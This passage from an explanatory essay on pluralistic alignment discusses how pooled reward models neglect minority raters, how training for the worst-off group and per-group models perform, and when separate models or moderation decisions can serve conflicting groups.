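| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
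| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

By the second row, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences no better than chance. A developer might not notice, because overall accuracy at 10 to 1, weighted by group size, is still about 69%, the same as with equal groups.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model for each group, then training one language model to make the lowest group score as high as possible. The developers don't need to know in advance which group each rater belongs to. They start with several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts her choices, refit the models and repeat. With two simulated groups, this sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

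At each step of training, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the language model for that group. GPT-2 then wrote reviews that were both positive and short. For the larger model, GPT-4 judged how often its replies were better than those of the untrained model, by each group's standards:

| Pair of groups | Pooled ratings at 10 to 1: majority, minority | Worst-off training: same two groups |
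|---|---|---|
| First | 55%, 45% | 58%, 60% |
| Second | 54%, 46% | 55%, 56% |
| Third | 56%, 45% | 58%, 56% |

The minorities gained 10 to 15 points, and the majorities lost nothing. But some of the improvement probably came from the data, because the training for the worst-off group used simulated groups of equal size. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal groups, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points, which isn't much on a test of 50 prompts. Since both groups could do well, the replies were hybrid goods for tastes that hardly conflicted.

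With the hundred galaxies, an AI that maximized the smaller of two linear utilities would give each nation 50, even if one nation had ten times as many people. Like a weighted sum, this rule needs a common unit, but a nation that exaggerates its utility gets fewer galaxies instead of more. If we multiply B's utility by ten, B needs only a tenth as many galaxies as A to reach the same utility, so B gets about 9 and A gets about 91. B would therefore gain by understating how much it values each galaxy.

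*MPO* (2025) shows mathematically that training for the worst-off group still optimizes a weighted average of all groups' scores, but with weights that shift to whichever group is doing worst. For any outcome, the lowest group's score equals the lowest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on that group.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers a less drastic protection, in which developers who can collect only limited feedback try to bring every group up to a minimum standard of service. Maximizing average utility can leave a group below its minimum even when there is enough feedback for all groups to reach theirs. Weighting the groups suitably can correct this.

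### A separate model for each group

Developers can also train a separate model for each group instead of a single compromise model. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's ratings, which it treats as the majority's model, and continues training it on a minority's ratings alone. Other methods describe each individual's preferences as a mixture of a few shared components, and can estimate that mixture from a handful of the person's choices.

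The results depend heavily on how developers define the groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that such methods usually need stable, coherent groups, but people's preferences change and it can be unclear which group they belong to. Groups can also contain minorities. The training data for *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) labels a group's most common answer as preferred and every other answer as rejected, even if many members chose it. If 45% of a group give one answer and 40% give another, the model is trained only towards the first.

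In the same work, giving every group an equal training budget produced unequal improvements, just as equal shares of resources don't necessarily satisfy everyone equally.

Developers can also model people's views separately but lose the minority's views by averaging everyone's together at the last step. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests three designs for software that detects hate speech. One design has a separate output for each person who labelled the training posts, but averages the outputs to make its decision. On posts that the labellers disagreed about, roughly 70% of the predictions from all three designs, including this one, matched the majority, and only 30% matched any dissenter.

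### Copies of a model

Unlike galaxies, language models can be copied. Suppose 80 users want cheerful replies and 20 want short ones. A company can train two models and run as many copies of each as it needs, so all 100 users get what they want. But a galaxy given to one group is unavailable to the other. Success with separate models is therefore weak evidence for dividing galaxies, since using separate models requires little sacrifice beyond the expense of training and running them.

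*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a single model can serve different people. It can present a range of reasonable answers, take on a perspective the user chooses, or vary its answers in the same proportions as a population's. The first resembles a hybrid good, the second gives each user something like her own share, and the third works like a lottery with odds set by the size of each group. The analogy is limited because a user who dislikes an answer can usually ask again, while an AI's conversion of a galaxy is permanent.

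Separate copies of a model are less useful when one decision applies to everybody, as it often does when a website moderates posts. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a single model rates the severity of cyberbullying, and its predictions are adjusted to reflect how much the human raters disagreed. The adjustment slightly improved the fit to both men's and women's ratings. But the difference in error between the two groups hardly changed (0.037 compared with 0.038), and the single model couldn't represent which group was right about a particular comment. Separate models could represent each group's judgement, but someone would still have to choose whose to follow.

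The website could hide a comment only from users whose group considers it abusive. Those users would not see it, but the person it insults may care much more that other people can still read it.
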